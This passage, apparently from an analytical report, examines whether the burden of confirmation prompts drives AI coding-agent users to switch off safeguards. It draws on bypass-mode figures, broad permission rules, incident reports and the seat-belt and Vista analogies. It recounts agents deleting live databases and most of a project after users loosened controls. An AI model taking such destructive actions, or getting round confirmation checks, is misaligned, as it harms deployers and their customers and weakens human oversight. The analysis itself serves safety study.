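A large loss can also widen the gap between the deployer's interest and everyone else's. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $20,000 can pay at most a fifth of a $100,000 loss, leaving others to bear the rest. If the team couldn't survive such a loss, it should keep the agent away from the customer database, whichever policy has the lowest average cost.

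### One booking that loses value while it waits

The totals so far assume nothing is lost while a request waits. Suppose one of the 40 outward calls is the earlier $200 booking, whose value halves every two hours. If the booking is correct and a reviewer takes an hour to answer, the delay costs about $59. Asking about everything then costs $1,023, which is more than the no-caution policy costs, and staging costs $934.

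Asking about everything loses its $36 advantage once that single booking has waited about 35 minutes, a little less than the average wait for a user's next message in SyFI TraceLab's records. The staging policy has a larger advantage, which would last for almost three hours of waiting. A wait of 3.2 seconds, which was typical for Caper's reviewer, would cost about six cents.

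## Judging whether the costs lead deployers to switch caution off

The comparison of the four policies holds only if the team keeps running the one it picks. If the team has the agent stage local changes and ask about the rest, but someone puts the agent in bypass mode a week later, the team has paid to set up the policy and then bears the full $1,000 of daily harm anyway.

Zhong and colleagues studied agents misusing files and concluded that too many uninformative prompts drive users to approve everything. There is strong evidence that people loosen the controls on their agents, but it is harder to show that the costs are the reason. Some deployers have responded to accidents by tightening controls.

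### Four responses to costly caution

People who find caution too burdensome can turn it off, widen the agent's permissions until the software checks very little, approve requests without reading them, or stop giving the agent the work. Only some of these responses show up in the settings.

| Response | Trace in the settings | Trace in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Turning it off | Bypass mode set as the starting mode | Sessions with almost no confirmation requests |
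| Widening permissions | A growing list of "allow" rules | Fewer requests, though the agent does as much as before |
| Approving without reading | None | Answers within a second or two, and approval of planted false requests |
| Not using the agent | None | Fewer sessions, or none for certain kinds of work |

Users of Anthropic's Claude Code can choose a starting mode for sessions in its settings files. They can also change mode during a session with a keyboard shortcut, so counting starting modes misses some of the switching. Even bypass mode keeps one safeguard, requiring the agent to ask before deleting the user's home folder or the top of the file system.

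When users widen an agent's permissions out of impatience, the permissions stay widened after the impatience has passed. If a user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Anthropic's Claude Code saves the choice in the project's local settings file. Wang and colleagues point out that such clicks only widen what an agent may do, and that no product they reviewed had a principled way to narrow it again. They trace one well-known accident, in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, to settings that let it write to live systems during development work.

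Approving without reading is harder to detect, and surveys probably understate it. *Let the Agent Do It?* combined 18 interviews with a survey of software practitioners. Of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver something, which suggests that deadlines matter as well as the number of requests.

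People who stop using an agent disappear from the usage data. A drop in use could also mean that people find the prompts tiresome or, conversely, that they don't trust the protections. Two interviewees were avoiding the agent's risks rather than its prompts. One preferred to delete files personally when a deletion was justified, and the other never gave an agent sensitive data.

Blocking one way to switch off caution can push people towards another. If an administrator forbids bypass mode, a user tired of prompts can still click "approve" every time, and the settings will look cautious.

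### What Claude Code's users had changed by mid-2026

The best figures on settings come from Anthropic, which published them in August 2026.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing shell commands | 49.5% |
| Had a rule allowing any shell command | 5% |
| Had rules nearly as broad | 43% |
| Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
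| Interactive sessions that began in bypass mode | 25% |

The "nearly as broad" rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python without asking, including scripts it wrote itself. It can therefore delete files or send data as easily as an agent with full shell access.

Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, 48% of users had practically unlimited rules, which is almost everyone who wrote a rule. If they are shares of rule-writers, about 24% of active users had such rules.

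A separate count slightly supports the lower figure. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files published on the code-sharing site GitHub. It found that 14.5% allowed any Python program, 14.4% allowed any program in Node.js (a system for running JavaScript), and 2.6% let the agent open a new shell and run anything. At most 31.5% of the files, then, had any of these rules. However, one developer can have many files and needs only one broad rule to count in Anthropic's figures. Anthropic's data are also about five months newer, and Anthropic reported that the share of users with rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

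UpGuard also found that 22.2% of the files let the agent delete files without asking, while only 1.1% contained a rule forbidding anything. Most developers keep these files private, so those who published them may be less careful than average.

Some users may have widened Claude Code's permissions without meaning to. According to UpGuard, when a user keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code offers to add a rule that can cover every use of a command. Someone who only wanted to stop being asked about one script may have given permission for all scripts.

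In the 62% figure, a user who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless test command counts the same as one who has worked in bypass mode for months. The 25% figure is a share of sessions, so the share of users may differ. If people who start in bypass mode each run three times as many sessions as other users, they make up only 10% of users.

Anthropic's figures also don't show how many bypass sessions ran on isolated machines. Anthropic tells users to choose bypass mode only in environments such as containers or virtual machines, where the agent can't do damage. A user who follows that advice has replaced confirmation requests with isolation, which may well be safer. This could be common, since 82.2% of respondents in the survey of practitioners were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The share of all sessions that ran with no real protection could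 therefore be anywhere from close to zero to 25%.

The figures don't show why people skip approvals either. The Decoder, a news site, reported on an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Growing impatience could explain the difference, but so could growing trust, more ambitious tasks or improvements in the product. People who disliked the agent may also have quit before they became experienced users, leaving a group that was more trusting from the start.

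Trust seems to play a part. In the survey of practitioners, 31.8% said they oversaw an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. If trust is the main reason they relaxed, making caution less burdensome won't persuade them to resume it, because they weren't reacting to the prompts.

### Causes in 290 reports of misuse

Reports of accidents give a better idea of people's reasons. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) were issues users filed on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. The reports describe 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses not yet shown to cause damage.

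Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290, or about 28%. Zhong and colleagues say the users accepted the risk of automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. This is the most direct evidence that people turn caution off because it is burdensome.

Another 41 reports involved a sandbox that didn't fit the work. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, project builds or access to graphics processors. The software then offered to run the failed command again outside the sandbox, and repeated offers led some users to switch the sandbox off entirely. But some of the 41 reports involved sandboxes that were too loose, such as those that let an agent delete project files or leak passwords stored inside. Fewer than 41 people must therefore have disabled a sandbox out of frustration.

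In one report, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had removed the protection completely because that was the obvious way to unblock a legitimate task. A temporary exception for the duplicates, or a staged deletion that the user could inspect, would have been enough for the cleanup.

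Public reports can show causes like this one, but not how often they lead to harm. People don't file issues when an agent runs unsupervised and nothing goes wrong, so there is no count of the sessions in which automatic approval was harmless. The reports also overrepresent people who post on GitHub and accidents bad enough to write about.

Comparing the reports with usage data could give a misleading picture of how dangerous bypass mode is. Automatic approval contributed to 28% of reports, and 25% of Claude Code sessions began in bypass mode. The similar percentages might suggest that bypass mode is hardly more dangerous than any other, but the reports cover 13 products over two years and include weaknesses that had harmed nobody, while the 25% describes one product in mid-2026. People may also choose bypass mode for safer work or on isolated machines.

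### Testing the argument premise by premise

The argument that costs lead deployers to switch caution off has four premises:

1. The costs of caution are immediate and fall on the deployer.
2. The harms that caution prevents are rare and fall partly on other people.
3. Switching caution off is easy.
4. No cheaper form of caution is available.

If all four premises are true, a deployer has good reason to drop caution even when keeping it would be better for everyone. Each premise is true only in some settings.

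#### Who bears the costs

Users feel the drawbacks of caution immediately. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that a prompt every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent to work faster. But in a company, the person who answers the prompts often doesn't set the policy or bear the consequences of mistakes.

Suppose 30 of the invented team's 40 outward calls are emails, including one of the two unwanted calls. An employee who clicks "don't ask again" for emails saves 15 minutes a day, worth $22.50. If reviewers catch 17% of unwanted actions, the team also loses protection worth $85 a day, for a net loss of $62.50. The employee gets the time back and may never hear about the loss. In this case, the time spent on approvals leads a user to undo the deployer's policy, against the deployer's interest.

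Costs can also lead deployers to look for a less burdensome check instead of switching caution off. At Nuro, the self-driving company, engineers hated watching for approval prompts, but Vorwerck reports that skipping permissions was too dangerous for the company to approve on security and legal grounds. So one engineer began building a substitute in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a colleague.

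#### How rare the harms are and who suffers them

Serious harm is rare enough that most people won't learn about it from their own experience. Tang and colleagues found about one episode of hard-to-reverse damage for every 1,870 coding sessions. At that rate, a developer who runs ten sessions a week would go more than three years, on average, before seeing one. Each uneventful week in bypass mode also makes the prompts look less necessary.

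The claim that harms fall partly on others is also well supported. In April 2026, an agent running in Cursor deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the outage lasted 30 hours and disrupted both PocketOS and its customers. PocketOS itself still suffered badly. Bearing only part of the harm raises a deployer's break-even, but even half the harm from a disaster can be more than enough to justify caution.

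#### How easy it is to switch off

Someone using an agent on their own computer can switch caution off with one setting or a few clicks. In an organisation, administrators can make this much harder by blocking bypass mode through central settings that employees can't override, though Anthropic doesn't publish how many organisations do this.

Turning caution back on is harder, because the old permissions remain. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, since they would let actions skip the classifier. But it keeps those rules in the settings file, and they apply again when the user switches to another mode. If a user leaves auto mode to review sensitive work by hand, an old rule could let the agent run any Python script unreviewed. UpGuard recommends reviewing the rules regularly for a similar reason.

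#### Whether a cheaper check is at hand

This premise was much stronger at the start of 2026. In April, Wang and colleagues reviewed 21 agent products and found none that used a model to check whether an action matched the user's intent. Users tired of prompts often had to choose between answering them and having no check.

Auto mode has since become the default in Claude Code, and in October Anthropic announced that it would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. In Anthropic's own test, its classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did, and it interrupts users much less. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he had wanted the hands-off pace of bypass mode without its risks, and found auto mode the better choice. For users like him, frequent interruptions were the reason to switch caution off, and auto mode removed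 that reason by interrupting less.

Other users may keep their current settings, because Anthropic left existing choices in place when it changed the default, although it planned to show some users a one-time prompt suggesting auto mode. The premise still holds for people whose tools lack such a check or whose work regularly triggers false blocks.

The change can be used to test the whole argument. If people used bypass mode mainly to escape prompts, the share of sessions that begin in it should have fallen sharply after August 2026. The share should have changed much less if they used it because they trusted the agent or worked on isolated machines. Anthropic could check this by publishing the same figures again, preferably counting isolated machines separately and following the same users before and after the change.

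### Deployers who became more cautious

Several companies added checks after accidents, although they disagree with outside reports about how far AI was to blame. In December 2025, a cost-reporting service in Amazon's cloud business went down in one region. The Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon blamed access controls that a person had misconfigured and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. It still began requiring peer review for access to live systems.

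By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. But the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening. If that account is right, the cautious default gave no protection once people had given the agent more freedom. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the new rule covers access by agents. So the rule is evidence that Amazon accepted more friction, but not necessarily more confirmation requests from agents.

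Amazon's retail business tightened its procedures in March 2026 after a separate series of outages. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, describes reports that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Amazon denied requiring this, and said that only one of the incidents it had discussed was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code.

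The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports a broader measure, which added "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 critical systems. NDTV quoted an internal memo that called the new practices temporary. Amazon limited the extra caution to 90 days and to the systems where a mistake would do the most damage. Whether any of it lasted longer would be better evidence of how much friction the company tolerates than the announcement is.

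After the PocketOS accident, the cloud company Railway, which hosted the database, made deletion easier to undo. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* shows that the agent deleted the data with a single web request. Railway recovered the data and expanded its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. The delay requires no extra step from the user at the moment of deletion, so nobody has much reason to switch it off. Its main drawback is that data someone wants deleted stays on the server for two more days.

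These cases come from news coverage, which has the same weakness as the 290 reports. News outlets cover a company that adds a review step after a public outage, but not one that quietly drops its review step. The cases therefore show that caution can increase after an accident, but not that it usually does.

Caution can also vary from task to task. The Gusto engineer switches out of auto mode for live infrastructure, and the Nuro engineer who built the substitute goes back to manual review when the agent comments on a colleague's code. In the survey of practitioners, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission, and 76.6% looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Many people apparently adjust their caution to the stakes, which a count of sessions in bypass mode doesn't show.

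Legal duties can keep a control in place when the deployer would rather remove it. Mitchell and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight, including the ability to intervene and override a system's outputs. That requirement is aimed at high-risk systems, so it wouldn't cover most coding agents. They also object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically provide the required oversight. A company could pass an inspection with a log of approvals for requests that nobody read. Insurers could also make checks a condition of cover, once they have enough claims to tell which checks are worth requiring.

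### Seat belts in 1974 and Windows Vista in 2007

US regulators required most cars of the 1974 model year to have an interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers wore belts far more often in these cars than in the previous year's models. But many hated the interlock, partly because a heavy bag on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting, and some had it disconnected.

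In October 1974, Congress barred the regulator from requiring seat-belt interlocks and limited mandatory warning buzzers to eight seconds. Belt use remained low until states began requiring it, starting with New York in 1984. About nine in ten front-seat occupants now wear a belt.

The interlock's history supports the argument about costs but suggests that the second premise isn't essential, since people campaigned to get rid of the device even though a driver without a belt bears most of the harm personally. The history also shows that caution can end for everyone at once. Most drivers of the new cars didn't disable their interlocks, but enough complained to get the rule abolished. A company that receives daily complaints about an agent's prompts could likewise remove them for all its staff, including those who had been reading them.

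Windows Vista, released to the public in January 2007, included User Account Control, which dimmed the screen and asked for approval when a program needed an administrator's powers. People complained so much that Apple mocked it in an advertisement, yet a Microsoft manager said in 2008 that about 88% of users had left it on. The figure rules out mass disabling but doesn't show that users read the prompts. It also suggests that most users may keep a default setting even when it is unpopular and easy to change.

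Microsoft then made the caution less disruptive. Windows 7, released in 2009, still showed prompts when programs tried to change the system but, by default, stopped asking when users changed Windows settings themselves. During public testing, outsiders showed that this exception let a malicious program imitate the user and switch the prompts off without triggering one, and Microsoft had to close that gap before release.
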